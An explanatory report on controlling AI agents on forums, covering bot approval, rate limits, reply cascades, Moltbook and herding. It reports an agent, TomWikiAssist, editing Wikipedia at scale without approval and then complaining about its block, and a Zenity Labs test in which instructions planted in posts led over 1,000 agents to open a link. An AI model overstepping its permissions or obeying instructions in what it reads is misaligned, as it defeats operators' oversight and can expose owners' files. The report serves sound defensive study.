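Proof of personhood checks that a real person is behind an account and, in stricter versions, that the person has no other account. A passkey, a sign-in credential that someone unlocks on their own device, gives only the weaker assurance, because one person can unlock passkeys for many accounts. Even a one-per-person ID doesn't show who writes the posts, because its owner can pass the check and then hand the account to an agent or rent it out. If people rented out their IDs for $5 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000 instead of $93. That would deter many spammers but not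 a well-funded campaign.

A refundable deposit for each account burdens large operators more than small ones. At $10 per account, the operator of 1,000 accounts has to put up $10,000, while a hobbyist with one agent puts up $10. But $10 is a lot of money in some countries, and a forum that keeps the deposits of rule-breakers has an incentive to find violations.

Vouching is hardest on newcomers. Since 21 January 2026, anyone submitting to arXiv for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously an email address from a reputable institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026), which describes the new rule as an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions. A scientist can usually find a colleague to ask, but someone who comes to a home-repair forum with one question about a boiler will probably leave if they need someone to vouch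 for them.

A forum could reasonably let anyone make a few posts a day without verification, and ask for more evidence only from accounts that want to post more. Declared agents should be allowed more posts than unverified accounts, or operators will have a reason not to declare them.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia's volunteers worked out a system for controlling automated accounts long before language models. As it stood in May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy set out these steps:

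1. The operator creates a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and applies to run it for a particular task. The application states what the bot will do and how fast.
2. Other editors comment, and a member of the Bot Approvals Group typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
3. If the trial goes well and the community supports the task, the group approves it. A completely new task usually needs another application.
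4. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits and for repairing damage. Administrators may block an unapproved bot at once.

Without explicit approval, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute. This limit still allows 28,800 edits a day, far more than volunteers could check one by one. The policy therefore also asks operators to run bots slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary, except for the most urgent tasks. Bots without an official flag should edit more slowly than those with one, so operators benefit from declaring their bots. Creating pages on a large scale also needs approval. Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggested threshold of 25 or 50 pages.

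A trial works well for a bot that does one repetitive job, because its next thousand edits will resemble the first 50. The policy generally rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections. Almost everything an AI agent does on a forum depends on context, so 50 good comments are weaker evidence about the next thousand. A forum that borrows this system should keep checking samples after approval and require a new trial when an operator changes the agent's model or instructions. Reviewers who approve bots one at a time can also miss conflicts between them, such as two bots that keep undoing each other's edits.

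A language-model agent has already broken the approval rule. In early March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist wrote and edited Wikipedia articles, including one about a method of training AI models, until editors blocked it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes the angry blog posts it then published, in which it admitted to editing at scale without approval. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the agent also said that its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia but let it choose the articles, and that nobody had approved its changes.

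The agent wrote on its blog that its edits were accurate and properly cited, but volunteers would have had to check every edit to confirm that. The approval rule let them block the account without checking the edits. It didn't help them notice the agent, which by its own account had been editing for weeks. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent also filed a complaint about human editors' conduct, which gave volunteers more to read. Ilyas Lebleu, an editor who proposed stricter rules on AI-written text, told Reporters' Lab that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

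### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

Under its March 2026 policy, Reddit asks accounts to prove that a human runs them only if they show signs of automation. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said such cases would be "rare", and accounts that fail may be restricted, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit began with passkeys and Apple's Face ID. By November, Novaknown also listed World ID, which verifies people with a scanning device called an orb.

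Huffman said Reddit wanted to confirm that a person was behind an account without learning who it was. That isn't always possible, because age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some US states may require government ID (Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026).

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people the trouble. It also makes detector errors less harmful. In the earlier example of a forum with 1,000 accounts, most of the 95 people the detector wrongly flagged could pass a quick check and keep posting.

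Checking only suspicious accounts misses agents that avoid suspicion. Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts would have passed a check anyway, because each had a researcher behind it. This seems right for passkeys, since a single researcher could have unlocked all 34 accounts. A rule of one account per person would have been a greater obstacle, because the team would have needed 34 people.

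Reddit also removes content and accounts automatically. By its own count, it takes down an average of around 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone sees them, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity*. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that new AI tools reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%, removed nearly 2 million fake votes a day, and cut the time to act on hateful or violent content from hours to under five seconds.

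The fall in exposure is the most useful of these figures, because removals can rise when spammers post more. None of the figures measures how much spam remained or how many people lost posts or accounts by mistake. Replacing 100,000 accounts at the advertised price would cost spammers about $9,300 a day in total, so removals on this scale may not deter them. Bloomberg notes that Reddit still relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules.

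For a smaller forum, filtering software can reduce the queue as much as a cut in arrivals would. If it correctly handles 100 of the 600 daily items, the moderators can keep up with the rest. The gain is smaller if people appeal its mistakes, because moderators have to review the appeals.

A site can also try to keep agents out by closing the feeds that programs use to read it. This harms moderators whose scripts depend on the feeds and people who follow the forum in an RSS reader, which collects new posts from many sites in one place. It does not stop agents that use an ordinary web browser.

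### Why arXiv's cap didn't lower the total

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month, in any subject. Submitters also may not have more than three submissions in progress at once, a rule that dates to 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026). Boboris calls the monthly cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect from authors who use AI. In October 2026, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

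A per-person cap limits the total only if the number of people stays the same and many of them were above the cap. Suppose that in one month 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit ten, for a total of 1,260 papers. A cap of two would cut the heaviest submitters' output by 80%, but it would cut the total by only 13%, to 1,100. If 160 new people then submitted one paper each, the total would return to 1,260. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would match arXiv's record month.

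The cap counts only the person who submits a paper, so the same people can also get around it by taking turns with co-authors. An astronomer predicted on the blog telescoper (2026) that large collaborations would do this. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that taking turns works equally well for a paper mill, a business that produces dubious papers for sale. In the example, the 20 heaviest submitters could keep sending 200 papers a month if each found four co-authors willing to submit two each.

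The record doesn't prove that the cap failed. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have had about 41,500. The actual figure was slightly higher, but one month can easily differ from the trend. The cap may also have reduced the number of papers from the submitters who take up the most moderator time, which could have made the moderators' work easier even as the total rose. The waiting time, the rejection rate and the number of papers per submitter would show whether this happened.

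Avasthi's strongest objection is that the cap holds back people who cause no trouble, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which makes sense because they take time to review. But if moderators wrongly reject a sound paper, its author loses half of that month's allowance.

Letting people save unused allowance would help with the first problem. Suppose each submitter gains two credits a month, can hold at most six and uses one for each paper. The laboratory can then save its credits and post all three papers at once. A heavy submitter who starts with six credits can send at most 6 + 2t papers over t months, which is 30 in the first year instead of the 24 allowed without saving. Forums can use the same method for agents that usually post little but occasionally have a lot to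 report.

### Telling whether a limit works or silences people

The total number of posts can be misleading because it can fall when people leave or rise when people return to a forum that agents no longer crowd. The following measures are more informative together than separately.

| Measure | If the limit is working | If something has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a moderator's decision | Gets shorter | Stays long, perhaps because of appeals |
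| Agent posts per operator | Fall | Stay the same while posts per account fall |
| Share of human members who hit the limit | Close to zero | Includes many active, helpful members |
| First posts by new human members | Hold steady or rise | Fall |
| Questions that nobody answers | Hold steady | Rise because useful agents post less |

If agents go from making 20 posts a day on each of 50 accounts to 10 on each of 100, the average per account halves, but the total is still 1,000 posts a day. Many new accounts posting exactly up to the per-account limit are a sign that operators are splitting their activity across accounts.

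Silenced people are harder to count because many leave without appealing. Suppose a forum has 2,000 registrations started each month, and the share completed drops from 60% to 45% after it introduces an identity check. The forum gets 300 fewer new accounts a month, but it can't tell from that figure how many of them would have belonged to people rather than agents. To find out, it could exempt a random tenth of new registrations from the check, limit those accounts to a few posts a day, and examine by hand what they do over the next month. If the exempt group produces more ordinary members per registration started than the checked group, the check is turning people away.

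A cap on posting is harder to test this way, because all members share the same moderators and read the same threads. The forum could instead switch the cap on and off in randomly chosen weeks, then compare capped and uncapped weeks by the wait for a moderator's decision and the number of human posts. It should ignore the first day or two after each switch, while moderators are still working through the previous week's queue.

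## Preventing runaway exchanges between agents

Even agents that stay within a forum's posting limits can spend most of their posts answering one another. On a home-repair forum, one agent might suggest bleeding the radiators, another might thank it and add a tip, and a third might reply to the tip. Whether the exchange dies out or keeps growing depends on how many replies each post attracts.

### The reply ratio

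The reply ratio, R, is the average number of further agent posts that one agent post sets off. If n agents see a post and each has a chance p of replying, then

R = n × p

Suppose 40 agents read every post in one section of a forum, and each replies to 2% of what it reads. R is then 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. One post leads to 0.8 replies on average, those replies lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the original post, is

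1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.8, that comes to 5 posts. The formula only works when R is below 1.

If 80 agents read the section, R is 80 × 0.02 = 1.6, and each round of replies is larger than the one before. The tenth round would contain about 110 posts, and if the agents wake every half hour, the exchange would reach it in about five hours. The growth has to stop eventually. For example, if each agent posts at most once when it wakes, a round can't exceed 80 posts, but that still allows 3,840 posts a day. When R is exactly 1, the rounds stay the same size on average and the expected total has no limit.

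A single thread can turn out very differently from these averages. Even with 80 agents, about 35% of exchanges would die out by chance, including 20% in which no agent replies. Forum operators who add agents and watch two or three threads could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

### Why behaviour that is safe with few agents fails with many

The table shows what happens as more agents join, if each continues to answer 2% of posts.

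| Agents that see each post | R | Average number of posts in an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 50 | 1.0 | No limit |
| 80 | 1.6 | No limit |

Going from 10 agents to 40 adds fewer than four posts to the average exchange, but the next nine agents add 45, even though each agent still ignores 98% of what it reads. An owner who tests one agent can't predict this growth because it depends on how many other agents are on the forum, so the forum has to track R, the average number of agent replies to each post.

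People slow down without a rule, because they skip most posts when there are more than they can read. An agent reads whatever its software fetches, so it slows down in the same way only if the software fetches a fixed number of posts.

Two agents are enough for an endless exchange if both always answer anyone who replies to them. Even if only one agent sees each post, that agent always replies, so R is 1. The two agents could keep thanking each other until they used up their posting allowances.

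A forum's average can also hide a few dangerous threads. Suppose 20 agents see each ordinary post, but 420 see each post in a front-page thread, and 5% of posts are in those threads. The average is 40 agents per post, which gives an R of 0.8 and looks safe, but R in the front-page threads is 8.4.

### How to measure the ratio

Dividing all replies by all posts gives a misleading ratio. Every reply responds to exactly one post and opening posts respond to none, so there are always fewer replies than posts. The ratio is below 1 even during a runaway exchange, because the newest posts haven't had time to attract replies.

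A better method is to count the agent replies that each agent post from one day receives in the next 24 hours, then take the average. Some of those replies come after the sample day, so the average can exceed 1. Opening posts and comments need separate figures, since opening posts usually attract more replies but only comments can keep a chain going. This method misses agents that respond to a post by starting a new thread.

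### When Wikipedia's bots undid one another's edits

Wikipedia had an early scare about bots triggering each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) examined reverts, which are edits that undo an earlier one, across 13 language editions over the ten years to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while the average for people was 3. The paper described some of these exchanges as fights that continued for years.

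The 105 reverts work out to only about one every five weeks. Bots also edit far more than people, so they have more opportunities to revert each other.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis and examined what the bots had been doing. They found that most of the supposed conflict was routine and often cooperative work. For example, when an article moves to a new title, a bot updates an old link to point there. If editors later move the article back, another bot changes the link back too. In the data, the second edit looks like one bot undoing another's work, although both edits were correct.

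Real disputes between bots were a small part of the total. Moderators who see two agents answering each other repeatedly should therefore read some of the exchange before they intervene. The agents may be disagreeing, or one may be updating a price list each time the other reports a change.

### Moltbook's launch, rules and present state

Moltbook is the largest test so far of what agents do when they mostly read one another. It is a social network for agents that works like Reddit, except that people are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026.

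The site soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that its database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 people controlled those agents, an average of 88 each. Li (2026) adds in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the flaw let outsiders post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for about two days and reset every agent's access key.

Agents normally visit on the schedule described earlier. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Moltbook instructed agents to fetch the 15 newest posts and the top 10 in the "Hot" ranking. It also suggested checking the feed every few hours and posting "when you have something to share". An agent could therefore wake every 30 minutes but post only occasionally.

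Li reports that Moltbook had no posting limits at first. By the time Zenity Labs tested the site, a new agent could post once every two hours for its first 24 hours, and once every 30 minutes after that. An agent that posted the same text twice was suspended for 24 hours, and for a week if it did so again. These limits applied to individual accounts, and Zenity Labs got round them by opening more accounts and varying the text.

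On 10 March 2026, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook. Moltbook's team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

Moltbook is still running, but far fewer agents use it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. New posts dropped from nearly 43,000 a day at the end of January to about 10,000 a day by early October, when only a few dozen agents were joining each day.

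### Why replies on Moltbook did not run away

Moltbook had far more agents than the 80 in the example, yet most of its conversations stopped almost immediately. Holtz counted 6,159 agents that posted or commented in the site's first three and a half days. They wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Opening posts received 7.7 direct replies on average, while comments received 0.07. If R for comments is 0.07, an opening post should lead to 7.7 / (1 − 0.07), or about 8.3 comments, which matches Holtz's totals.

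The average comment was 1.07 steps from the opening post, and no chain was longer than five. The true R was probably somewhat higher, because about half of the comments were from 30 January, the day before Holtz collected the data, and could still have received replies.

The longer record also shows wide, shallow threads. In discussions with 25 to 99 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest reply chain typically had three steps. Depth grew roughly as the tenth root of the number of comments, so a thread with ten times as many comments would be only about 25% deeper.

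Much of the activity wasn't conversation. A small minority of agents wrote most of the messages (Holtz calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for posts and comments combined). Seven texts accounted for 16.1% of all messages, and one of them, a cryptocurrency advertisement, appeared 2,050 times.

Studies found that agents seldom answered each other, but their figures differ by a factor of about 20. Holtz's reciprocity of 0.197, given earlier, counts replies to comments as well as to posts. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found about 1% in data containing only direct comments on posts. If agent A comments on agent B's post and B answers underneath, only Holtz's figure includes the exchange. Forum operators who compare their own reciprocity with a published figure need to check which replies that figure includes.

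In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) randomly rearranged the links between agents while keeping each agent's number of links the same. Groups of three agents that included a mutual exchange were rarer in the real network than in the rearranged ones. The lack of mutual exchange therefore isn't just a side effect of a few agents writing most of the comments.

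The way agents found posts may explain part of this. Zenity Labs reports that spam pushed new posts off the list of the 15 newest in anywhere from under a minute to about ten minutes. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes has at most a one-in-three chance of seeing a post that stays on the list for ten minutes, and about a one-in-30 chance if it stays for one minute. So n in the formula was small even though the site was large.

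The opposite happened to posts that stayed at the top of the "Hot" ranking, some of them for more than 17 days. Agents fetched these posts again each time they woke, and some of the posts showed between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. An agent that sees the same post 48 times a day and has a 2% chance of commenting each time will comment about once a day. Here n has to be the number of viewings instead of the number of agents, and 40 agents would leave about 38 comments a day instead of 0.8.

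Scripts caused the largest surges. De Marzo and colleagues found that the 0.8% of posts flooded with spam held about half of the comments they had stored. Li traced 32.4% of the comments in an early dataset to four accounts, which were active almost entirely on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Lowering R would not have stopped these accounts, because they followed a script and didn't need replies. The limits on accounts and operators described earlier are the better remedy.

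Moltbook's low R is therefore weak evidence that agents will behave the same way elsewhere. A forum that notifies an agent whenever someone answers it would give the agent many more chances to reply.

### How much of Moltbook ran without people

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare war on humanity. Many observers took this for emergent behaviour, which arises from the agents' interactions without anyone asking for it. Li tested that interpretation by looking at when accounts posted.

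Li reasoned that an agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner often intervenes should post irregularly. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.2. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by humans.

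Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had made the five or more posts this test required. The test classified 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Five days earlier, Li had put the autonomous share at 26.5%, using a different method and a shorter period.

Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six popular themes. None was clearly autonomous, and three, including the founder of the "Crustafarianism" religion, posted irregularly. The phrase "my human", which many people found striking, echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions that agents share something they had helped their human with.

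The origins of these themes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Li could classify the first poster for only four of the six themes. Since 15.3% of classifiable accounts were autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The timing test also mistakes autonomous agents for human-directed ones, and the reverse. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts with probability s each time. Li's measure then comes to about √(1 − s). An agent that posts one time in ten would score 0.95 even with no human involvement, and it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to score below 0.5. Zenity Labs points out that an owner can dictate an agent's exact words and schedule the posts at regular intervals, so posts written by a person could look autonomous.

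Li relies mainly on the shutdown to confirm the method. In the first six hours after Moltbook returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular posters, which Li takes as a sign that people came back first. But from 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of active accounts counted as autonomous, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li explains this rise by saying scheduled agents came back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

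The 15.3% is therefore best read as the share of frequent posters that kept to a regular schedule. The share that acted without human direction could be higher or lower. Li's work still undermines the more dramatic claims, because it shows how easily a person could have been behind any of these posts. To show that a behaviour is emergent, researchers would need the agents' instructions and a log of what their owners told them. A forum needs the same records when its agents appear to gang up on a member, since the cause could be a runaway exchange or one person giving orders.

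### Instructions that spread through posts

Agents can also act on what they read, since they may mistake a stranger's post for an order, as described earlier. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, tested this on Moltbook by posting a harmless request with a link to a page that only recorded visits.

In less than a week, agents at more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries opened the page. Several agents can share an address and one agent can use several, so the address count only approximates the number of agents. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many agents read the posts and ignored the link, so the test doesn't show how likely an agent that reads a post is to follow the link.

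Opening a link is a minor action, but the same agents may be able to read their owners' files or send messages. In laboratory tests before the campaign, agents mostly ignored posts that read like crude commands. A filter that checks only for suspicious wording would therefore miss many of the posts that agents act on.

Some agents also published their own versions of Zenity Labs' posts, so an instruction can have its own reply ratio, equal to the number of agents that read it times the chance that each one passes it on. If 80 agents read a post and 5% repeat it, the ratio is 4. A safeguard that blocks three-quarters of these repeats lowers the ratio to 1, but it must be below 1 for the spread to die out. With 1,000 readers, that would require fewer than one in a thousand to repeat the post.

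Posts that urge readers to act are common on Moltbook. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found such language in 18.4% of posts. Most of it needn't be malicious, since "try restarting the boiler" also tells the reader to do something. A help forum can't ban instructions, so harmful ones are hard to filter out.

### Controls and which part of R each lowers

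A forum can reduce the number of agents able to answer a post (n) or the chance that each agent answers (p). The table shows five controls applied to the earlier example of 80 agents, where R is 1.6.

| Control | What it lowers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-depth cap of three | p, to zero after three levels of replies | About 9 posts |
| Cooling-off period after each agent's post | n, as more agents have to wait | The exchange dies out after roughly 50 posts |
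| No automatic replies to agents | p, to zero for posts labelled as an agent's | No replies, if every agent post has a label |
| Treating posts as untrusted data | p, but only for acting on or repeating instructions | Ordinary replies continue |
| Stop switch | n and p, both to zero | The exchange ends at once |

A reply-depth cap limits the exchange to about 9 posts (1 + 1.6 + 2.6 + 4.1). It should count only consecutive agent posts and reset whenever a person comments, so that it doesn't cut off conversations between people. The cap doesn't stop threads from growing wide, as Moltbook's did. Hiding posts from agents that have already seen them would help more with those threads.

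A cooling-off period bars an agent from a thread for a while after it posts there. Once 30 of the 80 agents are barred, only 50 can reply and R is down to 1. As more agents post, R drops below 1 and the exchange shrinks. The period has to last until the thread has dropped out of view, or the agents will return and restart the exchange.

Making every agent wait longer before replying is much less effective. If agents replied every six hours instead of every half hour, R would still be 1.6 as long as they saw the same posts. Ten rounds would take 60 hours instead of five, which would give moderators more time to notice the exchange but wouldn't end it.

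A ban on automatic replies to other agents is probably the best default for a forum that wants agents to help people. Members can still ask one agent to check another's answer. The ban depends on labels, but it works even when many are missing. If a fifth of agent posts have no label, R is 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and an exchange averages 1.5 posts. Labeling more than 37.5% of agent posts would bring R below 1. The forum can reject banned replies sent through its official interface for programs, but not those an undeclared agent posts through a web browser.

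Treating posts as untrusted data means the agent's software marks them as material to read, not as instructions to follow. Models sometimes follow instructions in posts anyway, so it is safer to limit what the agent can do as well. An agent that reads a public forum shouldn't have access to its owner's private files, and it should ask the owner before opening links or running programs. The forum doesn't control software on other people's machines, but it can require these precautions before approving an agent and remove hidden text from the posts it sends to agents.

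A stop switch cuts off agents' access while people carry on posting. It should work for one thread, one operator or the whole site, so that moderators don't have to shut out every agent because of one bad exchange. An exchange can go from one post to about 100 in five hours and could get out of hand overnight, so the switch should trigger automatically, for example after 20 agent posts in a row. It also has to run on the forum's own servers, because an agent caught in an exchange may not act on a request to stop.

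Switching agents back on doesn't change R. If 80 agents still see every post and each answers 2% of them, the next exchange can grow just as fast. Before restarting them, the forum could limit each post to 40 randomly chosen agents, which brings R back to 0.8.

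## Keeping agents from copying one another's judgments

Limits on posts and replies don't stop agents from influencing one another, because an agent can copy a judgment by reading a vote count and voting the same way. Within a thread, each copied vote can influence later ones, and this feedback loop can settle a question in hours. A slower loop forms when a forum's posts reach chatbots or training data and the judgments in them return to the forum in new posts.

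### How two votes can decide a thread

Suppose a home-repair forum has two competing answers to a question about a boiler, and agents vote on them one after another. Each agent alone would pick the right answer 60% of the time. While the answers are tied or one vote apart, each agent uses its own judgment. Once an answer leads by two, the agents start herding. Each one treats the lead as better evidence than its own judgment and votes with it, so the lead can only grow.

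The answer that first gets two votes ahead therefore wins. It is the right one with probability

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

On average, the outcome is settled after about four votes. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 98% of the time, as described earlier, but these agents are right 69% of the time whether 101 of them vote or a million. A reader might see a vote of 101 to 0 for the wrong answer even though only two agents had assessed it.

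Each agent is behaving sensibly, because two independent votes are better evidence than one. But later votes add no information, even though they appear to.

Real agents don't follow such a strict rule. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents how many of their contacts had shared a political post, then asked whether to share it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, an agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, an agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The share of contacts was 20% in both cases, so agents that ignore a small lead on a quiet forum might follow a proportionally equal one on a busy forum. But these agents all ran on one small model and were instructed to maximise engagement, so agents with a different model or instructions may respond differently.

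### The Music Lab experiment with agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of herding among agents. It adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets, or "worlds". In most worlds, participants could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in those worlds than in those without counts.

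For the new version, Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 songs, so no model could know how popular they were. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It read all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
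|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by count, with counts |

That makes 12,960 agents for each model and 168,480 for all 13. Every world ran on a single model and started with all counts at zero.

The main measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far choices in an influence world moved away from the same model's independent choices. If a song received a share pᵢ of the recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ in the independent world, then

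D = sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all songs

D is zero when the two sets of shares match and large when a few songs get most of the recommendations in the influence world but few agents chose them independently.

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence, and 12 diverged further under strong influence, where the list was sorted by popularity. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because sorting by popularity increased people's divergence by a larger factor, not because agents became more independent.

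Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares, so nine times the divergence doesn't mean that nine times as many choices changed. Suppose two songs have equal shares in the independent world. If their shares in an influence world are 60% and 40%, D is 0.02. If they are 90% and 10%, the shares have moved four times as far, but D is 0.37, about 18 times as large.

Hashemi and colleagues also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between influence worlds. It was more than twice the human level in models that don't reason step by step before answering, but on average only slightly above the human level in reasoning models. In all 13 models, under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

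### Whether agents recover from a bad start

A poor early choice does less harm if later voters correct it. To test for this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into earlier and later halves and compared each half with the independent ranking of the songs. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence and from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence.

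Agents showed no such consistent improvement. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Longer runs might still have corrected the rankings, but most people read a forum thread before thousands of votes have accumulated, so a late correction would help few of them.

More capable models generally herded less. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to that of people, while the small model Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large as people's. Stronger models have come out since and may herd less still. But even the models that herded less didn't reliably correct their early choices.

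### Limits of the comparison with people

The human figures come from a different task. People in Music Lab listened to songs, chose how many to play and downloaded the ones they wanted, while agents read lyrics, always chose four and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people also saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark, and the factors of nine and four aren't precise measures of how people and agents differ. The comparison between agents that saw counts and agents that didn't is much more reliable, because everything else was the same.

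There is also no right answer to which song is best, so a song that becomes popular by luck isn't a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that judgments became less independent, but not that they became less accurate. On a help forum, the same behaviour could make answers worse, or better if the early voters happen to be experts.

Small details of the set-up may also matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same personality description in different layouts before a game in which players can cooperate or betray each other. The layout alone changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by only one. Hashemi's team reports two robustness checks, which varied the randomness of the models' output and the number of songs agents could read, but not the layout of the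 descriptions. Their broad result is credible because it appeared in 13 models, but the exact size of the effect could differ with another prompt.

### Stories and word games in mixed groups

Most forums that admit agents also have human members, which could weaken herding. In *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran networks in which 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots repeatedly picked a neighbour's story, changed it and passed it on. In agent-only networks, the stories were varied at first, but their variety declined sharply. Mixed networks kept the highest variety, and people in them wrote more varied stories than people who saw only other people's work.

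An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), suggests why. Every network began with a story about a man called John, whose cat was playing with his lost key. People kept John, the cat and the key. Agents soon dropped them but drifted towards the same few themes, such as space and dreams. In mixed networks, agents added new material and people kept parts of the old story, so the stories were more varied.

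Readers found the more varied stories less creative in that version, rating the mixed networks' stories 2.3 out of 5 for creativity and the agents' stories 3.6. Which group is most varied also depends on the task. Human-only networks were the least varied of the three in the 2025 study, but *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that chains of human writers produced more varied stories than chains of agents.

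A question-and-answer forum needs good judgments more than varied ones. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a known answer. Players tried to guess a hidden word, and each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning to that word. The best guess from one round went to the next player as a hint.

| Players | Average of best scores | 
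|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 65.3 |
| Both models | 72.8 |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |

The mixed human and AI groups also did better overall than the all-human groups, although the all-human groups caught up in the last rounds. Gemini agents playing alone mostly stayed close to the hint they received, even when it was poor. Only 37% of their guesses within a game were different words, compared with 58% in mixed groups. People were more willing to abandon a bad hint, which gave the agents better places to search. Combining two models improved results about a third as much as adding people did.

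This task favours mixed groups because everyone can see at once from the score whether a new guess is better. Forums seldom have such feedback. If agents on a forum stay close to a wrong answer, a person who suggests a different one may get no votes.

### Less polarisation can mean only more agreement

Opinions may also converge in mixed groups. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), participants in networks of 25 positions discussed whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, they read their neighbours' statements, picked one and rewrote it. A language model then coded each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for neutral. Polarisation was the variance of these codes, so an even split between yes and no would give a value close to 1.

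Polarisation ended at 0.45 in the human-only network, 0.36 on average in networks of Grok agents and 0.20 in the mixed network. Neighbours also agreed with each other most in the mixed network.

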